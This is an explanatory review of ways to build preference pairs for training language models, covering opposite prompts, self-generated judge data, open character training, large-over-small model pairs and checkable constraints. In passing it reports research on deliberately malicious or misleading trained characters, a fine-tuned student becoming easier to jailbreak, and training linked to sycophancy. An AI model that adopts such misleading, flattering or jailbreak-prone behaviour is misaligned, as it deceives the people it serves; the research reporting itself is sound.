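Opposite prompts did clearly better with the 7B model, but their lead was very small with the 30B model. GPT-4, which judged a larger set of replies, even preferred the outlines from the student trained on AI-judged preferences 64 percent of the time in the 30B comparison.

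These comparisons change both the answers and the labels. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues kept the answers from the opposite prompts and had the judge relabel them. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the student trained on the original labels in 86 percent of comparisons, on both harmlessness and helpfulness. With the 30B model, it preferred that student in 55 percent of comparisons on harmlessness and 47 percent on helpfulness. LLaMA-7B could write a good and a bad answer on request, but it couldn't reliably identify the better one afterwards. LLaMA-30B labelled the answers about as well as the rule did.

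Another comparison used a student trained by SFT on the chosen answers alone. With 7B data, human raters scored it about the same as the RLCD student on harmlessness (4.49 versus 4.51) but much lower on helpfulness (3.27 versus 5.73). Using the rejected answers with reinforcement learning therefore helped a great deal on helpfulness but hardly at all on harmlessness.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because the judges were so weak. The reward model trained on the 7B judge's harmlessness labels agreed with human labels 35.6 percent of the time, well below chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which reply is "less harmful" may pick the worse one because it has seen the word "harmful". Their own 7B reward model, trained on pairs from opposite prompts, reached 52.4 percent. In 2023, adding worked examples to the 30B judge's prompt already raised its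 reward model's agreement from 45.7 to 57.0 percent, slightly above the 55.9 percent for opposite prompts, although the student model trained with it gave much the same apologetic non-answer to many different questions. The best judges of 2026 are far better at recognising a correct answer, so avoiding a judge's mistakes is a weaker reason to use opposite prompts than it was.

### When the instruction fails

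An instruction to answer well doesn't guarantee a better answer. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) points out that sampling is random and that models sometimes misunderstand instructions. The problem may be worse with models that have already had safety training, unlike the base models Yang and colleagues used. *Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) reported that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher on goodness with a prompt describing a malicious character than with no prompt, because it refused to play the part. A rule that marked the answers to the malicious prompt as rejected and those given without a prompt as chosen could easily get the order wrong.

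The method that Liu and colleagues propose, DLMA, adds a check. The model first writes answer $a_1$ under a positive prompt $p_+$ and $a_2$ under a negative prompt $p_-$. It then computes how likely it would have been to write each answer under each prompt, and combines the results into a score:

$$R = \ln\frac{\pi(a_1|p_+)}{\pi(a_1|p_-)} - \ln\frac{\pi(a_2|p_+)}{\pi(a_2|p_-)}$$

Liu and colleagues say it is difficult to explain directly why this works, and they justify it with an assumption about how prompts affect each word. But the score is also the logarithm of the odds derived earlier for a source rule, with the positive prompt as source C and the negative prompt as source R. A score of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1 that $a_1$, rather than $a_2$, came from the positive prompt.

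The positive prompt's answer is not always the better one. On questions from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 preferred that answer in only 35 percent of pairs with scores between 0 and 10, though some of the rest were presumably ties, and in 80 percent of pairs with scores above 30. The size of the score is therefore useful even when there is little doubt about which prompt produced each answer.

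DLMA uses that size in the DPO loss by subtracting a multiple of the score, within fixed limits, from the quantity inside $\sigma$. The student therefore has to separate a high-scoring pair further before the loss becomes small. The label still comes from the prompts, but its weight depends on the model's own probabilities.

The score works only on text that the model wrote itself. With Llama2-7B, it agreed with human labels on 79.4 percent of the model's own pairs but only 51.0 percent of the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, which other models had written. Asking Llama2-7B directly which answer was better gave 56.8 percent agreement on its own pairs and 52.2 percent on the original ones. The score probably fails on outside text because the model is very unlikely to write that text under either prompt, so the ratio between the two tiny probabilities reflects little about safety.

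In GPT-4's comparisons on the same dataset, DLMA's student beat a student trained with RLCD in 43 percent of cases and lost in 25 percent. The full method won 30 percent of comparisons against a version without the score and lost 17 percent. Against a version that used reinforcement learning in place of DPO, it won 42 percent and lost 15 percent, so DLMA's lead over RLCD may owe more to the training method than to the score. Replacing the opposite prompts with a single prompt hurt most, with the full method winning 53 percent and losing 24 percent. DLMA also beat DPO trained on the dataset's human labels by 45 percent to 34, but the two training sets differed in their answers as well as their labels.

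### Altered questions that train a judge

A model can produce a bad answer without being told to answer badly. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a user's question normally and then write a second question that was "highly relevant but not semantically identical". If the user asked how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, the second question might ask how to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius. The model then answered the second question as well as it could. Both answers were paired with the original question, the first as the chosen answer and the second as the rejected one.

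This fits RLCD's second criterion well, since the rejected answer can be fluent, detailed and polite and still fail to answer the question. Wang and colleagues also tried directly asking for a bad answer. After one round of training, the judge trained with altered questions scored 83.8 on RewardBench, compared with 80.7 for the one trained with directly requested bad answers.

Wang and colleagues used the pairs to train a judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rather than a chatbot. For each of about 20,000 reasoning questions from real users, the judge wrote up to 15 assessments of the two answers, each with its reasoning and a verdict. They kept one assessment whose verdict matched the constructed label, and discarded the pair if none did. They then fine-tuned the original Llama model on these assessments, used the improved judge to write new ones, and repeated the process.

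Five rounds raised the judge's RewardBench score from 75.4 to 88.3. The same procedure with human labels from HelpSteer2 peaked at 87.0. Most of the gain came in safety and in the Chat Hard category, where the score rose from 58.9 to 84.2. Chat Hard includes pairs whose rejected answer responds to a similar but different instruction, so part of the gain may come from training on the same kind of mistake. The judge's agreement with human experts on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8 to 78.9 percent.

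If a developer uses this judge to label new answers, the resulting pairs are AI-judged, even though the judge learned from rule-constructed ones. Humans also influence the judge indirectly, since Wang and colleagues note that the method needs a starting model that already reflects human preferences reasonably well.

### Open Character Training

Opposite prompts can also teach a model a whole personality. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use character training to encourage traits like curiosity and open-mindedness in their assistants, but they have not published the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open version in *Open Character Training* (November 2025).

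The method starts with a constitution, in this case a list of about ten first-person statements. Maiya and colleagues wrote constitutions for 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, sycophantic, loving and deliberately malicious ones, and one devoted to human flourishing. The humorous character's list includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Other researchers have made pairs from political party manifestos.

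A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen answers after being given the constitution and told to act it out. The student wrote the rejected answers to the same questions without seeing the constitution. The three students, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, each learned each character separately. The questions came from an existing dataset and a new set written to bring out the traits. Training used DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, plus a small SFT term on the chosen answers and a penalty for drifting from the original model.

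In RLCD, only the prompt differs between the two answers. Here the answers also come from different models, so training on the pairs rewards GLM 4.5 Air's knowledge and habitual phrasing as well as the character.

A second stage used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead of preference pairs. The student, which had partly learned the character by then, wrote 10,000 reflections on itself, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Training on these texts was meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out.

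### How well the characters hold

Maiya and colleagues tested which traits a model tends towards by observing its choices rather than asking it to describe itself. They offered it two traits from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. A judge then read the reply and guessed which trait the model had chosen. They calculated an Elo rating for each trait from 25,000 such replies. The three models' trait rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so quite different models had become similar in character.

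Elo ratings fell for traits opposed to the constitution, although the constitution lists only desired traits. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the constitution's spirit. Elo ratings are relative, so some had to fall when others rose, but which ones fell is still informative.

Maiya and colleagues also tried to break the character by telling the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier then guessed the character from the reply. On average, the trained characters remained easier to recognise than those created by a system prompt or by steering (altering a model's internal activations as it writes). In a harder test, the untrained model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model wrote the next one after the user said "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1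 is perfect.

| Student | After DPO | After DPO and introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Training on the preference pairs produces much of the character, but a student model trained only on them slipped out of character more often when the conversation already contained an ordinary assistant's reply.

A judge model also rated the fully trained students more coherent than prompted ones in 89 percent of comparisons for Llama, 93 percent for Qwen and 57 percent for Gemma. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the chosen answers, so preference leakage could have inflated these figures. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model evaluators may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend human raters and other judges.

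The paper reports notable losses on standard benchmarks only for the malicious character, whose constitution encourages misleading answers, but its results include at least one exception. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing character and to 47.4 with the loving one. Both drops are several times the margin of error.

Later studies have tested the released models. *EigenBench* (2025) describes a method in which models judge each other's answers against a constitution, and its results support the claim that training made Llama more loving. *Side Effects of Character Training* applied that method to all 11 Qwen versions, using moral dilemmas. Training on a constitution raised the model's score on that constitution by an average of 156 Elo points. The gain was only 15 points for the goodness constitution, probably because Qwen's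 earlier training had already covered goodness. Training on any other character, even the loving one, made the model less good. The sarcastic model gained 140 points on the malicious constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be malicious.

This link to malice didn't appear when Qwen only received the sarcastic constitution as a prompt. Perhaps the training generalised too far, or perhaps the student learned something specific to GLM 4.5 Air's sarcasm. Using a teacher and student built from the same model would help distinguish these explanations. *Side Effects of Character Training* also tracked the loving model during training and found that much of its gain came in the DPO stage.

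A model's behaviour in character doesn't show what it treats as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that character fine-tuning can produce fluent performances while changing models' internal representations surprisingly little. Open Character Training had an intermediate effect, and the larger of the models tested began to adopt the character's worldview.

### Character training without pairs

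Much of the 2026 work on character training dropped the preference pairs. *a list of research directions in character training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested replacing the DPO stage with on-policy distillation, partly because DPO doesn't carry over well to models that reason at length before answering. In on-policy distillation, only the student writes answers. The teacher, with the constitution in its prompt, supplies the probability it would have given to each successive word, and training reduces

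$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y|x) - \ln p_C(y|x)\big]$$

where $p_C$ is the teacher's probability for the student's answer. This reaches its minimum of zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, whereas DPO with a small $\beta$ aims past the source of the chosen answers, towards an exaggerated version of the character.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used this method with a copy of the student as the teacher, so the constitution was the only difference between teacher and student. They wanted the model to be moderately cautious with money and other resources. It should take a guaranteed $40 over a coin flip for $100, but choose a 75 percent chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5. They trained the students on open-ended situations, without any examples in the multiple-choice format of the main test.

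Dhoot and colleagues compared distillation with other methods, including DPO on 600 rule-constructed pairs in the test's format, where a formula for risk aversion determined the chosen answer. When they changed the test's format, their best students based on two Qwen models made the desired choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for DPO and the other methods trained on the original format. With two Gemma models, those methods did as well as distillation or better. The figures for the best students somewhat overstate distillation's performance, since each student was the best of 12. Because the DPO pairs taught answers to multiple-choice questions, the comparison doesn't show how distillation would perform against training on pairs like those of Maiya and colleagues.

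In the constitution, statements about identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than procedures for particular situations. All four models also became more inclined to favour immediate rewards, which nobody had intended. Using the same model as teacher and student removes differences between models, but training a model to adopt a character can still change its other traits.

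Other projects use different methods. *OSPD* (2026) also uses on-policy distillation, for role-played characters, and treats DPO on pairs of in-character and out-of-character answers as a baseline. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) writes the character into the model's pretraining text. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained beneficial traits with reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios and found that the gains extended to new areas and persisted under adversarial pressure. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger found that when later training rewarded a model for answering harmful requests, a character taught without preference pairs slowed this learning but did not prevent it.

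## Pairs built from a stronger and a weaker model

In Open Character Training, a large model wrote the chosen answers and a small model wrote the rejected ones, but only the large model had a constitution to follow. Developers can leave out such instructions and rely on the models' difference in ability. Both models answer the same prompt, and the rule marks the answer from the stronger model, usually the larger one, as chosen.

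### Forerunners

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, used a rule of this kind to train a chatbot called ALMoST. Five versions of Meta's LLaMA answered each of 10,000 prompts. The versions differed in size, from 7 to 30 billion parameters, and in the example conversations they saw first. Kim and colleagues assumed that larger models, more examples and better examples would each produce better answers. They ranked the five answers accordingly and trained a reward model on the resulting pairs.

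The ranking was often wrong, and the errors made the reward model's training unstable. Kim and colleagues therefore removed answers with phrases such as "I don't know" and pairs in which the chosen answer was suspiciously short. They also trained another reward model on 20,000 comparisons from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and kept only the pairs on which it agreed with the rule, which left about 13,000. The rule still ordered the answers by model size and examples, but the selection of pairs depended partly on human preferences. In a small test with 80 questions, human raters preferred the finished 7B chatbot 55 percent of the time over Alpaca, which was trained on answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT.

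Self-play fine-tuning, which Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, pairs human-written answers with the student's own and always treats the human answer as the chosen one. After each round of training, the student writes new rejected answers for the next. Under the formula for source rules, the reward shrinks to zero as the student comes to write like the human authors, so the method can bring a student up to the level of its chosen answers but has no obvious way to take it further.

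### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues argue that preference tuning can make a student better than the chosen answers it is trained on. Under their delta learning hypothesis, this happens with some natural preference pairs whose chosen answer is no better than what the student can already write, so SFT on that answer hurts or at best does nothing. The delta is the quality gap between the two answers in a pair.

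The experiment with bold headings fits this description because a program can measure "quality" without error by counting headings. Training on pairs that preferred three headings to two made the student use far more than three, while SFT on the three-heading answers made it use fewer than before. SFT on answers with nine headings raised the average from 5.9 to 24.6, as expected if imitation helps only when the examples exceed what the student already does, though this also shows that SFT can overshoot its examples.

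Headings are an easy case because a student model can always add another one, but it can't become more accurate just by doing more of what it already does. Geng and colleagues' experiments with ordinary answers were better evidence for general quality, but the gains were small, with an 8B Llama model gaining about half a point from weak data. They then tried the idea on a full training recipe.

### A small pair in place of a GPT-4o judge

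The recipe came from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had published all of their data. They had collected answers to about 271,000 prompts from strong models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. GPT-4o scored the answers, and each pair used the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected. DPO on these pairs made an 8B student that had only been through SFT much better.

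Geng and colleagues kept the student and the prompts but removed every model with more than 3 billion parameters. One small model wrote all the chosen answers, and the next smaller model in its family wrote all the rejected ones. After removing duplicate prompts, they had 264,806 pairs for each combination of models. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and instruction following.

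| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's pairs, judged by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

Preference data from the best pair of small models worked as well as Tülu 3's data, even though GPT-4o had rated Tülu 3's chosen answers higher (4.44 out of 5, compared with 3.98). Data from the same two Qwen models also raised OLMo 2 7B's score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's own judged data. With SimPO, a related method, in place of DPO, the Tülu student scored 62.4.

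However, Qwen 2.5 3B is weak only on average. It scores 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the student began at 31.2. The student's rise to 42.6 on that test could come partly from imitating a model that is better at math, which would be less surprising than the hypothesis. The Llama pair provides cleaner evidence, because the student already scored higher than Llama 3.2 3B on both the knowledge test MMLU (66.1 against 62.9) and the school mathematics test GSM8K (76.0 against 75.7), and still rose to 68.8 and 81.5. Even pairs built with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scores only 66.2 on GSM8K, raised the student to 79.8 on that test.

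Geng and colleagues read some of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs to see what the student might be learning. In some, the larger model had solved a problem the smaller one got wrong. In others, it gave more detail or worked through its reasoning where the smaller model stated only the result. They found no single respect in which the larger model was always better. The rejected answers were longer on average, probably because the smallest models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

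### Relabelling the same answers

Tülu 3's recipe differs from this one both in the models that wrote the answers and in its use of a judge to label them. To test the labels alone, Geng and colleagues kept the answers by Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B and had GPT-4o score them, as in the Tülu 3 recipe. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5 percent of the pairs. The researchers then trained the same student model on each set of labels.

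| Student's score | Labels from the size rule | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 benchmarks | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| MMLU | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| MATH | 42.6 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.7 | 62.4 |

The averages are similar, but the scores differ more on two benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, the student trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 4.7 points higher. One plausible reason is that GPT-4o can choose the smaller model's answer when only the larger model repeats a misconception, whereas the size rule always chooses the larger model's answer. On AlpacaEval 2, the size rule did half a point better. Geng and colleagues attribute this to length, because GPT-4o's labels made the student's answers there about 200 characters longer and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length. If they are right, the size rule's lead comes largely from GPT-4o favoring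 long answers when it labels pairs.

This is the most informative comparison available between a source rule and a strong judge, because both label the same answers. The labels differed on nearly one pair in five, but the average score barely changed. In many of those pairs the two answers were probably about equally good, so neither order taught the student much. For general ability, always preferring the stronger model's answer worked about as well as using GPT-4o's judgment of each pair. Yang and colleagues had found a similar result for opposite prompts when LLaMA-30B relabelled the answers, but LLaMA-30B was a weak judge.

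The test covers one pair of models with a clear gap between them. Geng and colleagues compare the 80.5 percent agreement with an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human raters about 65 percent of the time. This comparison makes the size rule look better than it should, because any two methods will agree more often when one answer tends to be clearly better. The test also leaves out the judge's role in choosing which answers to pair. In the Tülu 3 recipe, GPT-4o picks them from a pool, but here it could only rank two given answers.

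### How large the gap should be

Geng and colleagues tested how much the quality gap matters by pairing seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 combinations of a larger and a smaller model. They trained the Tülu student on each combination, and measured the gap by having GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from every model from 1 to 5.

Students improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, then their results levelled off. Tülu 3's own data fell on the same curve. Both it and the data from Qwen 3B over 1.5B have gaps above 0.55, which helps explain why they performed equally well. Very wide gaps did no harm here, whereas Xiao and colleagues got worse results when they paired the best and worst of many samples from one model. Under a source rule, a narrow gap also makes more of the labels wrong, because the smaller model writes the better answer more often.

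The quality of the chosen answers mattered less. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and it helped more the stronger that model was. With preference tuning, chosen answers from a model about as strong as the student worked nearly as well as those from far stronger models. Preference tuning with Qwen 3B's answers as the chosen ones even beat SFT on Qwen 72B's answers, although this student had already been through SFT on high-quality data and may have had little to gain from more. Chosen answers could still be too weak, as when preferring Qwen 1.5B's answers over Qwen 0.5B's improved the student less than expected from the size of the gap.

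Two combinations made the student worse than it was before training. Both used the 72B model's answers as chosen, and the rejected answers came from the 32B model in one case and the 14B model in the other. During this training, the student became less likely to write either answer in a pair, which the DPO loss allows. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most damage when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then discourages good behaviour. They leave open what the gap between two answers needs, apart from its size, to be useful.

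### Why a weak pair can help a strong student

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. The task is to sort random points into two classes on either side of a flat boundary. Each model is an arrow perpendicular to its boundary, and the closer its direction is to that of the true boundary's arrow, the more accurate the model is. Two teachers label every point, and training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's label and less likely to give the worse teacher's. When the two labels match, the adjustments cancel. On average, each step therefore moves the student's arrow in the direction of the better teacher's arrow minus the worse teacher's.

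Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a model's arrow and the true one, so that a perfect model has $\alpha = 1$. Scale every arrow to length 1, and let $e$ be the part of a model's arrow at right angles to the true one, which represents its errors. The subscripts 0, $c$ and $r$ stand for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The theorem states that training for a suitable length of time will very probably improve the student if there are enough dimensions and

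$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle$$

The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the difference between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The angle brackets on the right measure how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. Neither teacher has to be better than the student.

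Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles, so the right side is usually close to zero. If the student is 80 percent accurate and the teachers are 70 and 60 percent accurate, the left side is about 0.096. With 2,000 dimensions, the right side typically differs from zero by about 0.013. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of such pairs of teachers will improve the student.

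The improvement may be very small. If the two teachers' errors are unrelated, the same geometry implies that training can raise this student from 80 percent to about 80.2 percent at best, and that training indefinitely would lower it to about 57 percent, below both teachers. If the teachers' errors point in the same direction, they largely cancel, and the student can reach about 87 percent. Two models from one family probably share many of their errors, which may be a good reason to pair them. But real models' errors aren't random directions, and the theorem doesn't account for the plateau at 0.55, because it predicts gains that keep growing with the gap. It is best read as explaining how such learning is possible.

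### The OLMo 3 recipe

The Allen Institute for AI used large-over-small pairs to train OLMo 3. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes how the institute combined them with judged pairs. The model's two versions are Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly.

The institute's usual method needed a varied pool of models whose answers a judge could compare, but few open models showed their reasoning. For Think, its researchers therefore took every chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and every rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, on 200,000 prompts. They filtered out chosen answers that covered unsuitable topics or mentioned other companies' models. They did not filter the rejected answers, since flaws in them might make the contrast more useful.

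A 7B development version of Think averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before this stage. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average to 64.5, even though they came from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model that averaged 83.2, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The researchers suspect that SFT hurt because the student had already learned from better examples. The benefit of DPO lasted through the next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In a separate comparison, the student reached 74.1 after that stage with DPO first and 71.9 without it.

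For Instruct, the researchers tried to update a judged dataset from OLMo 2 by replacing the judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1 and using newer models to write the answers. The new data did no better than the old. They concluded that the new generators were all so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. They then included answers from weak models in every pool and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. The table shows how these changes affected a 7B development version.

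| Preference data | Average of 9 benchmarks | MATH | IFEval | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 47.7 |
| OLMo 2's judged pairs | 55.5 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 55.6 |
| New judge and new generators | 55.4 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 51.2 |
| The same, with weak models in every pool | 56.3 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 50.4 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 57.6 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 49.5 |
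| Both kinds combined | 60.4 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 66.9 |

The researchers had changed the judge and the generators at the same time, so the failure alone doesn't show which change caused it. The repairs support their explanation, because both widened the gap without changing the judge, and a better judge can't help much when nearly all the answers are equally good.

The best judged pairs and the size-ordered pairs led to almost the same average score. The size-ordered pairs were much better for mathematics, but they made the student worse at following checkable instructions than it had been before DPO. Think's score on that test fell as well. A judge may notice when the larger model ignores a detail of the request, whereas the size rule prefers that model's answer regardless. The difference could also come from the answers rather than the labels, since the two datasets contain answers from different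 models.

Combining the two kinds gave the best average. The researchers describe the two signals as complementary, and the instruction-following scores fit that description. But nearly 70 percent of the combination's advantage over the size-ordered pairs comes from one benchmark, BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Without it, the advantage would shrink from 2.8 points to about 1. The final dataset of roughly 260,000 prompts used both kinds. It also included 10,000 longer conversations in which only the last reply differed. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B wrote some of those replies, and GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 wrote the others. (Blank and colleagues later linked the size-ordered pairs to OLMo 3's sycophancy.)

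### Controlling length and the amount of training

Unlike Geng and colleagues' chosen answers, OLMo 3's were usually longer than the rejected ones. In a fifth of the size-ordered pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens (words or parts of words) longer, compared with 538 for the judged pairs. A model trained on such pairs learns to write long answers, which can help it reason through a problem but are tiresome in ordinary conversation.

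For the general chat prompts and the longer conversations, the researchers kept only pairs whose answers differed by no more than 100 tokens. This made the student's answers considerably shorter and lowered some scores, particularly in mathematics, but the researchers almost always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models themselves. After reinforcement learning, the student with length control also performed better than the one without it. The researchers think this is because reinforcement learning limited each of the 7B model's answers to about 8,000 tokens, and a concise model could do more within that limit.

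Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving or fell after around 75,000 to 100,000 size-ordered pairs, while scores on a mathematics competition kept rising for longer. The researchers therefore tried several dataset sizes and picked the best. The theorem suggests doing much the same, because in its setting a student that trains for too long also gets worse.

### When the larger model is not better

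The size rule depends on the larger model being better in the ways that matter, and in Geng and colleagues' safety tests it was not always better. Training on pairs with Qwen 3B's responses chosen over Qwen 1.5B's left the student as ready as before to refuse openly harmful requests. But its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, with resistance scores of 57.6 and 71.1, so the pairs may have taught the student to be more vulnerable.

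This can't be the whole explanation. In the Llama pair, the larger model resists jailbreaks better than the smaller one, yet training on that pair still lowered the student's score to 82.0. Training on Tülu 3's judged data instead lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suspect the prompts, which were the same in every case and may have offered few useful contrasts in safety.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, found another failure when training search agents, which answer a question by running several searches and reading the results. They trained Qwen3-8B on datasets that each came from a larger and a smaller model, both worse at searching than Qwen3-8B. The datasets from four model pairs raised its average score over seven benchmarks from 50.7 to between 50.9 and 53.7. The dataset from a fifth pair, in the ZeroSearch family, lowered its score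 on the benchmark MuSiQue by 1.3 points, although a 7B model had written the chosen answers and a 3B model the rejected ones.

ZeroSearch models learn to search using another language model that simulates a search engine and gradually makes the task harder. Sun and colleagues suspect that the 7B and 3B models trained at different levels of difficulty and so learned different behaviors, which would mean that the larger model wasn't simply a better version of the smaller one. They didn't test this explanation, but a second model family trained with a similar kind of self-play failed in much the same way.

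They also checked how often the size rule is right. An exact comparison with the known answer separated the two responses in only 18 to 24 percent of the pairs. In the rest, both responses were usually wrong. When only one response was correct, it came from the larger model in 84.5 to 89.1 percent of the search pairs but only 66.3 to 66.8 percent of the mathematics pairs. Out of 1,000 mathematics pairs, roughly 133 labels would favour the correct answer and 67 the wrong one, and this check can't assess the other 800. Three sets of these pairs nevertheless raised the student's average on reasoning tests from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2. The small surplus of correct labels may have been enough, or the student may have learned from other features, such as how the larger model lays out its reasoning.

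Some of what the search agents learned had little to do with correct answers. Before training, the student checked information on 57.2 percent of test questions and adapted its searches to what it had found on 23.6 percent. Training on pairs from the Search-R1 family raised adapting to 88.9 percent and cut checking to 5.3 percent, while training on pairs from the Qwen3 family raised checking to 75.9 percent and cut adapting to 14.7 percent. Both trained students scored better than the original, even though each used one of these useful behaviors less often.

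To combine such gains, Sun and colleagues trained a separate LoRA adapter on each dataset. An adapter is a small set of changes to a model's weights, and several can be merged into one. Merging the Search-R1 and Qwen3 adapters gave a student model that checked information in 61.2 percent of questions and adapted its searches in 56.7 percent. Merging all four adapters raised the average over the seven benchmarks to 58.0, compared with 53.7 for the best single pair. Training on all four datasets at once gave only 52.8, so how they were combined mattered as much as having more than one. This fits the results of Curci and colleagues, whose students did worse with a single pair of models than with a judged pool of many.

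## Pairs built from automatic checks and deliberate edits

The size rule marks the larger model's answer as chosen even when that answer is wrong and the smaller model's is right. For maths problems, a program can avoid this error by comparing each final answer with the known solution. Developers also build pairs this way from code that they can run against tests and from instructions such as a word limit. Because the order depends on the answers themselves, a single model, even the student, can write both. The method works only where a program can check the answer, and in the instruction dataset behind *VerIF* (2025), for example, only constraints on length and keywords, 22.3 percent of the total, counted as checkable.

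### From a prompt to a checked pair

Take the prompt "Why do leaves change colour in autumn? Answer in at most 15 words." Suppose a model gives three answers:

| Answer | Words | Check |
|---|---|---|
| "Trees stop making chlorophyll, so the yellow and orange pigments it was hiding become visible." | 15 | Pass |
| "In autumn, trees stop making chlorophyll, so the yellow and orange pigments that it had been hiding all summer become visible." | 21 | Fail |
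| "Frost burns the leaves." | 4 | Pass |

The program splits each answer at the spaces, counts the pieces and compares the count with 15. Marking the 15-word answer as chosen and the 21-word answer as rejected gives a good pair, because both contain the same explanation and only the shorter one keeps to the limit. But the program would also mark the four-word answer as chosen, even though its explanation is false and the rejected answer's is true.

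The formula for source rules shows what a student would ideally learn from such pairs. Suppose one model writes every answer, producing text $y$ with probability $p(y)$, and a fraction $q$ of its answers pass. Then

$$p_C(y) = \begin{cases} p(y)/q & \text{if } y \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ fails} \end{cases} \qquad p_R(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y \text{ passes} \\ p(y)/(1-q) & \text{if } y \text{ fails} \end{cases}$$

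The logarithm of $p_C/p_R$ is $+\infty$ for every answer that passes and $-\infty$ for every answer that fails, so the ideal reward depends only on the check. A real student falls short of this ideal because it is trained on a limited number of pairs and has no access to the checker. As with judged pairs, it also learns features that tend to accompany a pass, such as brevity if correct solutions are usually shorter.

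### Instructions with checkable constraints

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built preference pairs by checking answers against constraints. They added up to five constraints to ordinary requests, avoiding combinations that contradict each other, and collected answers from five models. The chosen answer had to meet every constraint, and the rejected one had to break at least one. This gave pairs for 31,751 prompts, but few of these prompts were hard. Even the best of the five models, Qwen-72B, met every constraint only 26 percent of the time. When a model did meet them all, the prompt had a single constraint in 54 percent of cases and five in 2 percent.

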